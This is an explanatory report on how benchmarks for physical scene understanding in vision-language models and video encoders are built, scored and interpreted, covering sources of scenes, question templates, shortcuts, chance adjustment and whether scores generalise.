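# Benchmarks for physical scene understanding in multimodal models: how they are built and whether their scores generalise

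## What physical scene tests ask and what their scores are taken to show

Physical scene understanding is the ability to judge how the objects in a scene relate to one another and what will happen to them next. It includes judging which cup is nearer, whether a stack of plates will topple, and where a rolling ball will end up. People do this at a glance, without equations. Over the past decade, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, to test how well artificial systems can do it.

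Most systems evaluated on these tests today are vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Researchers also test video encoders, which learn from video and output numerical representations instead of text. Researchers can't ask a video encoder questions in words, so they have to infer its predictions from these representations.

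A benchmark consists of items, each made up of an image or video (sometimes several), a question and a correct answer. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has 10,002 items, each with four answer options. The correct answer, called the ground truth, may come from a simulator, a measurement or human annotators. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on PhysBench and 50% on a yes/no question. GPT-4o, the best of the 75 models tested on PhysBench, answered 49.5% of items correctly, 24.5 percentage points above chance.

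A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the correct answer without the physical reasoning that the item's writer wanted to test. If the ball lands in the white can in most of a test's videos, a model that always answers "white" will score well without predicting the ball's path.

### Three kinds of question

Questions about properties and layout are about the scene as shown. In one PhysBench item, several objects are marked and the model has to name the one closest to the camera. Prediction questions are about what happens next. In another item, the model has to pick the can in which a ball is most likely to land. Questions about causes, or about what would have happened otherwise, fit best with prediction because they also depend on how things move over time. Plausibility questions are about whether an event could happen at all, such as a ball rolling off a table and hanging in mid-air. *PhysVista*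 (2026) divides the field in almost the same way, into perceiving physical states, reasoning about dynamics and assessing plausibility.

How much a model must see varies within each kind. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 test sets and sorted physical quantities by how much a model must see to infer them. Size and position can be inferred from a single frame, while velocity takes several. Mass and electric charge can be inferred only when objects interact, unless the designer has also made the heavy objects large, in which case one image is enough to infer mass. The survey found that many benchmarks involving mass allow a similar shortcut.

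This report does not cover textbook physics problems in which the solver reads values off a diagram and works through formulas, because they are a different kind of test.

### Infants, towers and collisions

Plausibility tests come from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that hidden objects no longer exist for them. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, measured how long infants looked instead of whether they searched. They showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180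 degrees, as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. Baillargeon and colleagues interpreted this as surprise, and inferred that the infants knew the box still existed and that one solid object cannot pass through another. A control with the box beside the screen and out of its path supported this interpretation. Psychologists call the method violation of expectation.

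The trouble is that the impossible event was also the one with the familiar full swing. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, wrote the problem down as a sum. Looking time starts from a general level L. A change in the screen's swing since the first phase adds an amount S, and no change subtracts it; a change in whether a block is present does the same with an amount B; an impossible event adds P and a possible one subtracts it. For infants who first watched the full swing without a block, this gives:

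- impossible event: L − S + B + P
- possible event: L + S + B − P
- difference: 2P − 2S

The difference is positive if impossibility surprises infants (P above zero), but also if they know nothing about solid objects and prefer the swing they have seen before (S below zero). Bogartz and colleagues tested 36 infants, varying both the first phase and the test events, and concluded that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times and impossibility did not. This conclusion does not fit easily with the 1985 control, where a preference for the full swing alone should also have lengthened looking.

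Both causes seem to affect how long infants look. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants. Infants looked longer at unexpected events, by 0.29 standard deviations, and at events that merely looked new, by 0.24. Age predicted the response to unexpected events, while habituation (repeating a scene until interest fades) predicted the response to visual novelty, which suggests two separate influences. One of two statistical checks suggested that journals had favoured positive results on unexpected events, so 0.29 may be somewhat high.

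Computer scientists adopted the method, along with the doubts about it. In *IntPhys* (2018), a system rates the plausibility of matched clips with and without a violation, and *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses the same design. For video encoders, researchers usually compute a surprise score from the model's output for each frame. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that, if a model's predictions capture real physics, possible videos should get lower surprise scores than impossible ones.

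Prediction tests owe much to experiments with toy blocks. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked, "Will this tower fall?" Measured against an exact simulation, people were right 66% of the time. They were nearly sure that a delicately balanced tower would fall when it stood. A simulation with small random errors in the blocks' positions, plus a light push, made the same mistake. Its predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.92, against 0.64 for the exact simulation. Geometric cues such as the heights and positions of the blocks, in effect a shortcut, explained people's judgements less well than the noisy simulation did. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, later trained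 a neural network to 94.6% accuracy on towers where people reached 65.5%, but found that only simulation-based models generalised to new situations as people do.

Question answering about physical events took its standard form with Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*. They used a physics engine to move cubes, spheres and cylinders across a flat tabletop and made 20,000 five-second videos of the resulting collisions. Each simulation ran for seven seconds, so the unseen last two supplied the ground truth for predictions. A program then filled fixed question forms with the colours, shapes and materials in each video and produced more than 300,000 questions of four types:

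- descriptive, such as "How many metal objects are moving when the video ends?"
- explanatory, about which object or earlier event is responsible for a collision
- predictive, about what will happen after the video stops
- counterfactual, such as "Without the gray object, which event will happen?"

CLEVRER's descriptive questions take a one-word answer. For explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions, the model marks each option as right or wrong, and the stricter of two scores gives credit only if every mark is correct. On that score, guessing gets about 25% on predictive questions, which have two options, and 10% or less on the other two types, which have up to four. In 2019, the network with the best descriptive score, 86.4%, got only 22.3% of explanatory, 42.9% of predictive and 25.1% of counterfactual questions fully correct, even after training on CLEVRER's videos.

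Newer models do much better. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, ran several on 1,000 CLEVRER scenes, leaving out the descriptive questions. They also gave one model the questions without the videos. The strict scores, in per cent:

| Question type | Guessing | Gemini-3-Flash, no video | Gemini-3-Flash, with video | GPT-5.5, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 7.2 | 27.0 | 50.3 | 77.2 |
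| Predictive | 25.4 | 24.7 | 42.7 | 85.7 |
| Counterfactual | 9.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 51.3 |

### Five steps of generalisation

A score describes the scenes in the test. Whether it holds for other scenes depends on how they differ, and a single example helps to keep the differences apart. Suppose a program generates videos in which a ball rolls down a ramp, leaves the lower end and drops into one of three bins. Each video stops as the ball leaves the ramp, and the model has to name the bin. A model that does well here might go on doing well over five further steps:

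1. New scenes from the same generator. The program draws fresh ramp angles and starting points from the same ranges as before.
2. Larger or longer scenes. The ball now crosses two ramps, or shares the ramp with other balls, or bounces off a wall before it drops.
3. A different visual style. The motion is the same, but wood grain replaces flat colour, the light comes from one side and the camera sits higher.
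4. A related task on the same physics. The model has to say whether the ball would still reach the far bin if the ramp were half as steep.
5. Real footage. Someone films a real ball on a real plank.

Passing step 1 is the weakest evidence, because any accidental regularity in the generator also appears in the new scenes. Step 5 matters most in practice but is hard to interpret. Texture, lighting, friction and camera shake all change together, so a drop in the score does not show which change caused it. Passing a later step also does not imply passing the earlier ones, since a model trained on a lot of ordinary video could pass step 5 and fail step 2.

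Scores on PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional puzzles, can depend heavily on how closely the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles. In each puzzle, a program places a ball so that two specified objects touch after everything moves under gravity. The puzzles come in families of 100 that share the same objects and goal, and the score, out of 100, is higher when the program needs fewer attempts. Melnik and colleagues report that a standard learning program scored 77 on new puzzles from families it had trained on (step 1) and 37 on puzzles from unfamiliar families. The best later programs scored 86 and 56, respectively.

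### Reading a high score and a low one

Researchers can take a high score as a sign that a model knows how objects behave and can apply that knowledge to new scenes, whether or not anything in the model resembles an equation or a mental simulation. GPT-5.5's 51.3% on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions is decent evidence of such knowledge. Guessing scores under 10%, and the wording of the questions gave Gemini-3-Flash no real help. The video doesn't show the answer, because the questions ask what would happen without an object that is present throughout the video.

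The score may instead reflect regularities in the test. Some of these are in the wording. Without any video, Gemini-3-Flash got 27.0% of the explanatory questions right, nearly four times the guessing rate, although Yi and colleagues had balanced the options to prevent this. Others may be in the videos. Yi and colleagues discarded every simulation in which the same two objects collided twice, so a model could learn to reject any predicted collision between objects that had already collided. That rule works in CLEVRER but fails on a billiard table. Knowing how the videos were made does not show whether any model relies on it.

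GPT-5.5's results on another benchmark fit either reading. It scored 85.7% on CLEVRER's predictive questions but 58.1% on 384 trials from Physion++, where the model predicts whether two objects will touch and guessing would score about 50%. Reliance on CLEVRER's regularities would produce such a gap, but so would real but partial knowledge, because Physion++ also requires the viewer to infer friction, bounciness or mass from how things move. Both readings can be true of one model. They predict different results for steps 2 to 5, because a change that removes the regularities should hurt performance that relies on them but not performance that comes from knowledge.

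Low scores are also hard to interpret. CLEVRER requires a model to recognise objects and events, work out their dynamics and follow the logic of the question, and the total score does not distinguish between failures in these steps. Chow and colleagues attributed most errors on PhysBench to faulty perception and missing physical knowledge. The scoring rule also affects the result. GPT-5.5 marked 76.7% of the counterfactual options correctly but scored 51.3% under the strict rule. Psychologists had the same problem with Piaget's search task. Infants who ignored the toy under the cloth may have known it was there but been unable to combine lifting the cloth with grasping the toy.

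One way to narrow down the cause of a low score is to have other tools do part of the task. Yang and colleagues combined Gemini-3-Flash with tools that reconstruct the objects in three dimensions, fit equations to their motion and simulate what happens next, removing an object if the question requires it. Gemini-3-Flash still interprets the question and gives the answer. With these tools, its counterfactual score rose from 16.6% to 70.6%. The model could therefore follow most of the questions and the answer format, so its low score must have come largely from how it perceived the scene or reasoned about motion. The comparison cannot separate these two causes because the tools took over both tasks.

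## Where the scenes come from

Benchmark designers get their scenes mainly from physics simulators, real scenes reconstructed and run in a simulator, filmed or internet video, and AI-generated video. Their choice affects how sure they can be of the correct answer and which steps of generalisation they can test. For example, a simulator can generate any number of new ramps, but it can't test whether a model also handles real ones.

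### Physics simulators

A physics simulator stores the position, speed, shape and material of every object and repeatedly computes where each will be a fraction of a second later. A renderer turns the result into video. The simulator has already calculated what happened, so the designers don't have to judge it.

Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Physion*, used a simulator called ThreeDWorld to build eight kinds of scene, or scenarios:

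- Dominoes: one object knocks over others in sequence
- Support: a stack may fall over
- Collide: two moving objects may hit each other
- Contain: bowls and similar shapes may hold other objects
- Drop: objects fall and bounce
- Link: objects are attached to each other, which restricts their movement
- Roll: objects roll or slide across a surface
- Drape: a cloth settles over other objects

The question in all eight scenarios is whether the red object will touch the yellow one before everything comes to rest. Contact is a simple sign of a more complicated outcome, such as whether a tower fell or a bowl held a ball. A yes/no answer also suits video encoders, because researchers can train a small classifier to predict it from the encoder's output.

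Bear and colleagues made the test clips in five steps:

1. They wrote several configurations for each scenario. A configuration sets the ranges for the objects' starting positions and other physical settings. It also varies things that should not affect the outcome, such as the camera position, colours, textures, background and bystander objects.
2. The program drew random values from these ranges, ran the scene until every object stopped, and rendered a video of 5 to 10 seconds.
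3. The simulator's collision records showed whether the red object had touched the yellow one, which gave the ground truth.
4. The researchers went on sampling until they had 150 test clips per scenario, half with contact and half without.
5. They showed viewers only the first 1.5 seconds, so that the answer had to be a prediction.

Physion recruited 800 people, 100 per scenario, and excluded 112 for careless or inconsistent answers. Each person judged all 150 clips from one scenario after ten practice clips. People were right 71% of the time overall, 81% on Collide and 69% on Dominoes.

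People did reliably worse than chance on some clips, and about a tenth of the clips had a human accuracy of 33% or less. In many of these, an object was teetering or another object blocked the view. The ground truth for such a clip is exact, but 1.5 seconds of video may not be enough to predict it, since a tiny change in the starting positions would reverse the outcome. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target. Bear and colleagues point out that a model that gets these clips right may be using different information than people do.

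Researchers can also use the simulator's records to test prediction separately from perception. Bear and colleagues gave some neural networks the true positions and shapes of the objects instead of video. The best of these matched human accuracy across the scenarios, while no network that worked from video came close. At least for the networks of 2021, the main difficulty was extracting physical information from video.

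The weakness of simulated scenes is that they vary little. Bear and colleagues chose plain toy blocks so that no one could answer from knowledge of how objects are usually arranged, such as cups on tables. The colours and backgrounds change from clip to clip, but every clip comes from the same renderer and one of eight scenarios, none of which includes liquids or jointed objects. They also released 3,000 clips per scenario for training models and fitting classifiers, all from the same configurations as the test clips. A model that uses them and then does well on the test has passed only the first step of generalisation. The test clips do at least show how the motion begins, whereas *DominoBench* (2026) tests multi-step physical reasoning from still images.

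### Reconstructions of real scenes

In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried to make realistic pictures while keeping the simulator's records. They used multi-view images of 53 real places and scans of 109 everyday objects, including shoes, toys and board games, and simulated the objects falling, colliding and deforming in those places.

The method relies on 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of soft-edged blobs. Each blob has a position, a spread, a colour and an opacity. Software adjusts the blobs until drawing them from each camera position reproduces the original photographs, after which it can draw the scene from new angles too. At this stage the blobs are only a picture in three dimensions, with no weight or stiffness. Cavada and colleagues turned them into a physical scene as follows:

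1. They worked out where the camera had been for each photograph, set the scale in metres and levelled the ground so that gravity pointed straight down.
2. They converted the scanned objects into blobs as well, and placed up to ten of them at random in chosen parts of the scene.
3. They treated the centre of each blob as a particle in a simulator. The place itself stayed fixed, while the objects could move and change shape.
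4. After each step of the simulation, they moved the blobs to their new positions and rendered a frame.

A scene has around ten million particles, too many to simulate one by one. The simulator instead describes the movement of all the objects with about a hundred numbers, together called z, and computes forces at about 10,000 sample points. At each time step, it looks for the z that minimises

½‖z − z̄‖² + h²E(z)

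Here z̄ is a simple forecast of the next state from the current motion, h is the time step and E is the potential energy, which rises when an object is squeezed or stretched. The first term, weighted by mass, keeps objects moving as they were, and the second makes them resist deformation. The solver also accounts for collisions and other forces.

The dataset contains 11,000 video sequences with about 15 collisions each. Every frame has 11 pixel-level maps, which cover gravity, collisions, deformation, material, motion, depth and object identity. Three of the maps include parts of objects that are hidden from view. Human annotators could not label forces in ordinary footage by eye.

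These labels are exact for the simulated scene but not always for the real object. The scans didn't include weight or stiffness, so Cavada and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate density and stiffness from four views of each object. They then computed the volume from the blobs and checked the values by hand. For 20 objects, they also compared the results with vendor data and found that the masses were off by 14.58% on average and the volumes by 36.09%. The mass treated as correct for a board game is therefore a reasonable estimate. GPT-5.5, which was also tested, may share some of GPT-5's mistakes, which could raise its score.

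Cavada and colleagues generated 141,000 questions with four options each and tested 56 vision-language models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, which answered a subset of 15,000 questions, scored highest, and the open model InternVL2.5-78B came close. Most of the others scored between 25% and 35%, hardly better than guessing. The open models scored 42.6% on naming materials but only 23.6% to 34.0% on properties such as density and stiffness. Across 41 models, the average score on eight common benchmarks correlated at 0.72 with spatial reasoning but at only 0.39 with questions about materials and 0.36 with mechanics. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how well people would do on questions about density.

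Two further experiments tested whether the models used the picture. In the first, Cavada and colleagues covered up the object each question was about, and 12 of 31 models improved. These models could apparently do better from the object's name, since an object such as a board game has a typical weight. In the second, the researchers used the simulator to rerun scenes with one change and asked the models what would happen. The models did at least as well as on the ordinary questions when an object had moved or changed size, but worse when gravity was ten times weaker. One explanation is that low gravity is rare in their training data.

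When a simulator keeps a setting constant, a model can learn the constant instead of the physics. Cavada and colleagues trained small networks to predict gravity from the internal activations of ten vision models, using only videos with Earth's gravity. On new videos with gravity from a tenth of Earth's to about twice Earth's, the error in the predicted strength rose for all ten models and more than doubled for five. A few extra simulator runs with other gravity values were enough to expose the problem, whereas filming real scenes under different gravity would be very hard.

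Reconstructed scenes still look somewhat different from real footage because the renderer handles shadows and shiny surfaces poorly. The simulator also has built-in assumptions about contact and materials.

### Filmed and internet video

Internet video is far more varied than anything a simulator produces, but usually no one has measured the objects in it, so people have to decide the correct answers. This took a lot of work for PhysBench, which combines internet material with simulated scenes and the designers' own footage.

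Chow and colleagues searched the web for physical phenomena such as school science experiments. They also downloaded 57,859 photographs from the image site Unsplash and used about 6,000 of them. They took around 500 clips of people and robots handling objects from existing datasets, and made 1,356 questions from driving footage. They rendered scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and simulated liquids, ropes, cloth and balls in Unity, a game engine. They filmed other scenes with an iPhone that also recorded depth.

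Eighteen graduate students in science and engineering then spent 4,000 hours on the material. They trimmed the videos and noted the physical principle behind each event. GPT-4o wrote captions and suggested questions, which the students corrected or replaced. Reviewers removed questions that were ambiguous, could be answered with common sense, or did not need all the images supplied. For simulated images, an object detector also had to find exactly the intended objects. Chow and colleagues keep the test answers private and score submissions online.

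The PhysBench items fall into four domains and 19 subclasses. The scores are in per cent:

| Domain | Subclasses | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object properties | number, mass, colour, other attributes | 56.9 | 97.1 |
| Object relationships | size, location, depth, distance, motion | 64.8 | 95.7 |
| Scene conditions | temperature, viewpoint, air, light | 30.2 | 94.9 |
| Dynamics | collision, throwing, manipulation, fluids, chemistry, others | 47.0 | 95.7 |

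People had almost no trouble with questions about scene conditions, but GPT-4o scored close to the chance level of 25%. This result is hard to interpret because the footage came from a mixture of sources. The driving footage was used for questions about movement, while many of the videos with changing light or camera position came from Blender, so a difference in scores between two domains may partly reflect a difference in footage. The filtering was also not fully successful. According to *PhysVista*, models can still answer some PhysBench questions from the wording, without the video.

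Most of the 75 models scored around 40%, but all dated from 2024 or earlier. *PhysNote* (2026), a system that has a model write down physical knowledge in structured notes, outscored every system it was compared with on PhysBench. These included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the result does not show how current models would do. Newer models have improved a lot on similar material. On PhysVista's physical dynamics questions, OpenAI's models rose from 49.9% (GPT-5.2) to 62.7% (GPT-6 Sol), and Anthropic's from 57.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 67.9% (Claude Opus 5.5). The PhysBench figure of 49.5% is best read as a measure of 2024 models. The same caution applies to Chow and colleagues' finding that larger models gained little on PhysBench, because they compared open models with only 3 to 13 billion parameters.

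Designers who film their own experiments can measure what internet footage leaves unknown. They can also choose events that depend on a single physical concept, so that a mistake is easier to trace. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, did both. The first part of their benchmark has 425 simulated and 44 filmed videos on four concepts:

- motion, such as a ball bouncing on the ground
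- object permanence, such as an object passing behind a row of columns
- support, such as an object near the edge of a table
- perspective, such as a sphere moving towards the camera

The second part is about physical constants and includes 234 filmed experiments. Objects fall freely or along a curve, a steel ball sinks through glycerine, corn syrup or honey, and a steel block slides down ramps with different coverings. A checkerboard in the background makes it possible to convert positions in the image into real distances. For the ramps, Upadhyay and colleagues fit a curve to the block's positions to find its acceleration a, and compute the friction coefficient as

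μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

where θ is the angle of the ramp and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the block slides at a constant speed, a is zero and the coefficient is simply tan θ. The faster it accelerates, the lower the friction must be. For the liquids, they calculate viscosity from the ball's final, steady speed. To check the method, they applied it to their own footage of falling objects and got 9.78 m/s², against a true value of 9.81.

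WorldBench mainly tests video generators, which receive the start of a clip and continue it. The paths they produced often looked right, but the accelerations were wrong. Vision-language models get a smaller test of 181 written questions, each with nine frames of video. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 50.3%, scoring 71.0% on motion but only 42.9% on object permanence. That comparison is rough because the categories are small. Judging by the percentages, there were 31 questions on motion and only 28 on support, where one answer changes the score by more than three points.

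WorldBench also has simulated and filmed versions of the same concepts, so the two sources can be compared directly. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that video generators performed similarly on both, and so attributed the models' errors to poor physical understanding rather than the difference in appearance. The averages support this conclusion better than the more detailed results do. The first part of the benchmark measures how well the objects in the generated video overlap with those in the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of NVIDIA's Cosmos averaged 0.42 on simulated scenes and 0.41 on filmed ones, but its score for perspective fell from 0.46 to 0.16 and its score for support rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The larger version of Cosmos-2 made falling objects accelerate at 8.4 m/s² when continuing filmed clips and 4.2 m/s² when continuing simulated ones, although the results varied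 widely between clips. The filmed scenes cover fewer situations, which may explain some of these differences. Still, similar averages are weak evidence that a score on simulated video will hold for real video.

### AI-generated video

Video generators can produce events that no one could film, such as a solid object melting into another. Developers also increasingly use vision-language models to judge whether generated videos obey physics, so these models need to be tested on such videos. *PhysVista* therefore combines real clips from WISA-80K with generated ones from VideoPhy-2, where people had already rated each video's physical plausibility from 1 to 5. A third collection, with recorded camera paths, supplies the clips for questions about camera movement.

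The 2,060 items get their ground truth in several ways. Annotators marked when a violation of physics starts and ends, and estimated the relative sizes of objects. For prediction questions, the designers hid the end of the clip and used it as the answer. Ground truth is harder to establish for counterfactual questions, because no one can rerun an internet video with a cobbled road in place of ice. For these, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the main event, the designers generated and ranked possible outcomes, and people checked the results. The ground truth is therefore in effect a considered opinion, whereas a simulator could produce it by running the scene again with the change.

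Models generally did better on real videos than on generated ones. The gap was small for spatial questions and for ordering frames, but much larger for predictions and for recognising when the video does not contain enough information. *PhysVista* takes this as a sign that models rely on patterns from normal footage and cannot cope with subtle violations. The gap in predictions could also arise if a generated video breaks the laws of physics in its hidden ending, because a model that correctly predicts what a real object would do will then get the item wrong.

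Mixing real and generated clips can also reveal the answers. In the plausibility task, every real video receives the top rating of 5, so a model could score well by recognising which clips came from a camera, perhaps from their texture or sharpness, without considering the physics. When models had to choose the more plausible of two videos, they did best on pairs with one real and one generated clip. This may be because the generated clip contained clear physical errors, or because its general appearance differed from that of the real one. Pairs of generated clips avoid this problem, and models did considerably worse on them.

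### The sources compared

Laboratory footage has its own row in the table below because measurement gives it advantages that internet footage lacks.

| Source | Exactness of ground truth | Realism | Control over single variables | Ease of making fresh scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Exact for the simulated scene | Low to moderate | High | High, by drawing new random values |
| Reconstructed scene in a simulator | Exact for simulated motion, estimated for mass and stiffness | High, apart from lighting | High | High with existing scans, lower for new places |
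| Laboratory footage | Measured, with small errors | Real, but plain settings | Moderate | Low, since each clip needs a physical set-up |
| Internet footage | Human judgement, or the hidden end of the clip | Highest | Very low | Moderate, since footage is plentiful but labelling is slow |
| AI-generated video | Mostly human judgement | Often convincing to look at, with unreliable physics | Low | High for the video, low for the labels |

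## How questions are written, answered and scored

A test item can be flawed even when its writers know exactly what happened in the scene. The question may have two reasonable answers, or the scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong.

### Three ways to write a question

The cheapest way to write questions is to have a program fill in templates, as in CLEVRER. People can also look at each scene and write a question about it, or a language model can draft questions for people to check, as GPT-4o did for PhysBench. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on eight benchmarks made in these ways. The largest, MindCube, has about 21,000 questions, all from templates, while MMSI, whose questions were written by people, has 1,000.

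A mistake in a template's code affects every question made from it. *ReSTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) checked STI-Bench, a set of 2,064 five-option questions about videos of rooms, streets and objects, against the original recordings. For questions about where objects are in scanned rooms, the stored answers were consistent with a missing conversion between two coordinate systems. Half of the "correct" positions were more than 2.61 m from the nearest real object. Another 287 questions asked for the camera's position without saying at what moment. In 1,014 questions, the option marked as correct did not match the more detailed answer stored with it, although many of these mismatches were only in format or rounding. Sun and colleagues repaired or confirmed 1,782 questions and dropped the other 282. They did not rerun any models, so the effect of these errors on scores is unknown.

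Templates also make it easy to train models for a benchmark, since anyone can generate more questions of the same form. *SpatialDuet* (2026) reports 82.6% for its own model on the CV-Bench benchmark. It excludes another model, which scored 91.2%, from the comparison because that model's developers had fine-tuned it on questions from similar templates.

Human authors can ask about things that no template covers, and they are more likely to notice when a question makes no sense. Their mistakes are usually scattered, so each one has to be found separately. When writing yes/no questions, they also tend to ask about things they can see, which makes "yes" the better guess unless someone balances the answers.

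Language models write questions quickly and vary the phrasing, but they tend to ask about what usually happens, which a model can answer without looking at the image or video. PhysBench still contains some questions of this kind. Cai and colleagues list a language model as curator for only one of the eight benchmarks, SITE, which also has the lowest human score on a common scale. Its questions may be less clear, or only harder. The SIBench team assembled their benchmark from existing test sets and preferred human annotations wherever they had a choice (*How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, 2025).

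### From a scanned room to a question

VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*, is a widely used test of how well models understand the layout of real rooms. It has 5,130 questions and none of them involve predicting motion. Yang and colleagues made it as follows:

1. They took 288 videos of homes, offices and factories from three public collections of indoor scans. Each scan comes with a 3D reconstruction and labelled boxes around the objects. They removed scenes with large gaps in the reconstruction.
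2. They converted the annotations into one format, which gives the size of the room, the number of objects in each category and the position of each box.
3. A program filled in templates for seven tasks. People wrote the routes for the eighth, route planning.
4. The program discarded ambiguous cases. For example, it dropped a question about which object is closest if two options were within 15 cm of each other, or 30 cm in large rooms.
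5. Reviewers answered the questions without seeing the ground truth and flagged those where they thought it was wrong. Yang and colleagues traced each error to its source, so that one correction could fix many questions.

A single video of an apartment supplies an example of each task:

| Task | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many bookshelves are there? | 2 |
| Absolute distance | How far is the kettle from the suitcase? | 1.8 m |
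| Object size | How long is the longest side of the sofa? | 282 cm |
| Room size | How large is the room? | 54.1 m² |
| Relative distance | Which of these is closest to the shoe rack? | One of four objects |
| Relative direction | If you stand by the sofa and face the suitcase, where is the microwave? | One of four directions |
| Appearance order | In what order do these objects first appear? | One of four orders |
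| Route planning | Which way should a robot turn at the table to reach the power strip? | Left, right or back |

To find the distance from the kettle to the suitcase, the program picks points throughout both boxes and takes the shortest distance from a point in one box to a point in the other. If an annotator has drawn a box too large, the stored distance will be too short.

Some errors survived the review. *ReVSI* (2026) checked all the questions on counting, object size and room size by hand. Some scans had missed objects that are clearly visible in the video, some doors and windows had impossible heights, and the room areas were often wrong for open spaces such as libraries. The project then re-annotated the objects, added scenes to bring the total to 381, and had people verify every new question.

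The changes reversed the order of some models. On counting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 45.3% on VSI-Bench to 60.1% on ReVSI, while the open model Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74.0% to 46.9%. Wrong labels are only part of the reason, because ReVSI also has more varied answers than VSI-Bench, where "2" is correct for 53% of the counting questions.

### Partial credit for numbers

Nobody can judge the distance from a kettle to a suitcase to the centimetre, so VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers. Its measure, mean relative accuracy (MRA), divides the error by the true value and compares the result with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%. The score is the share of tolerances that the answer meets:

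MRA = (1/10) × the number of thresholds θ for which |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the true value, and θ runs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A higher θ means a stricter test.

If a model estimates 2.4 m and the true distance is 2.0 m, the relative error is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.20. This is below the tolerances of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, so the answer meets six of the ten thresholds and scores 0.6. It misses the seventh, with a tolerance of 0.20, because the error must be strictly less than the tolerance. An estimate of 2.39 m would score 0.7, and 3.0 m would score 0.

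The same error in centimetres lowers the score more at short distances. An answer that is 20 cm off scores 0.6 when the true distance is 1 m, but gets full marks when it is 5 m. ReVSI has no distances under 1 m and more long ones, and most models score higher on its distance questions, which its designers meant to be harder. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 38.3% to 54.7%.

The measure gives odd scores on counting questions because the numbers are small. Answering three when there are two chairs scores zero, but answering two when there are three scores 0.4.

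### Options and guessing

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model can guess them. VSI-Bench's relative direction questions have two, three or four options depending on their difficulty, and random guessing gets 36.1% of them right, compared with 25% for relative distance. To compare tests with different chance levels, Cai and colleagues use chance-adjusted accuracy. When the chance level is the same for every question, this is

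(accuracy − chance level) / (100% − chance level)

Multiple-choice scores can be adjusted for chance so that random guessing scores zero on average and a perfect result is still 100%. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on MMSI, where every question has four options and guessing would get about 25%. After the adjustment, its score is 22.4%.

The formula does not correct for elimination. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. It may rule them out using real knowledge of the scene, or using patterns in the options themselves. Designers often make wrong options by raising and lowering the correct number, which leaves the correct one in the middle. Sun and colleagues found that always choosing the middle value scores 46.9% on 1,129 STI-Bench questions with numerical options, where the chance level is 20%.

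Their own first fix had the same fault. For questions about how far the camera had turned, they placed the wrong options 7.5 and 15 degrees to either side of the right one, so the middle value was correct in 179 of 185 questions. They then spaced the angles irregularly and varied where the correct one ranked among them, after which the middle value was correct in 20% of questions.

Some models also favour certain positions, such as option A. One remedy is to ask a four-option question four times, moving the options round each time, and give credit only if all four answers are right. Independent random guesses would then earn credit once in 256 tries on average. Cai and colleagues found that this left the ranking of models broadly the same, so they mostly used the ordinary method, which asks each question only once. Pair scoring applies a similarly strict rule to two near-identical scenes.

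Free-text answers avoid the problems with multiple-choice options but are harder to mark. *OmniSpatial* (2025) found that a simple pattern-matching program could not reliably find the answer in replies from models that write out their reasoning, and used GPT-4.1-mini to read those replies instead.

### Human scores and agreement

The human score for VSI-Bench comes from 400 questions, 50 for each task. Participants had unlimited time and could replay the videos, while GPT-4o received 16 still frames from each video in the original evaluation. Because people had much more information, their score is better suited to checking whether the questions are answerable than to comparing human and model abilities. With 50 questions per task, one answer changes the human score on a multiple-choice task by two percentage points.

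Other human scores are based on less data. The human score in *Frame Evidence* (2026), a set of Chinese-language questions about layout, comes from one participant, and there is no record of how many questions that person answered.

When the ground truth is a human judgement, designers need to check whether different people would make the same one, usually by having two annotators label the same items separately. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If two people each label 90% of clips "possible" at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, just as chance-adjusted accuracy subtracts the score expected from guessing.

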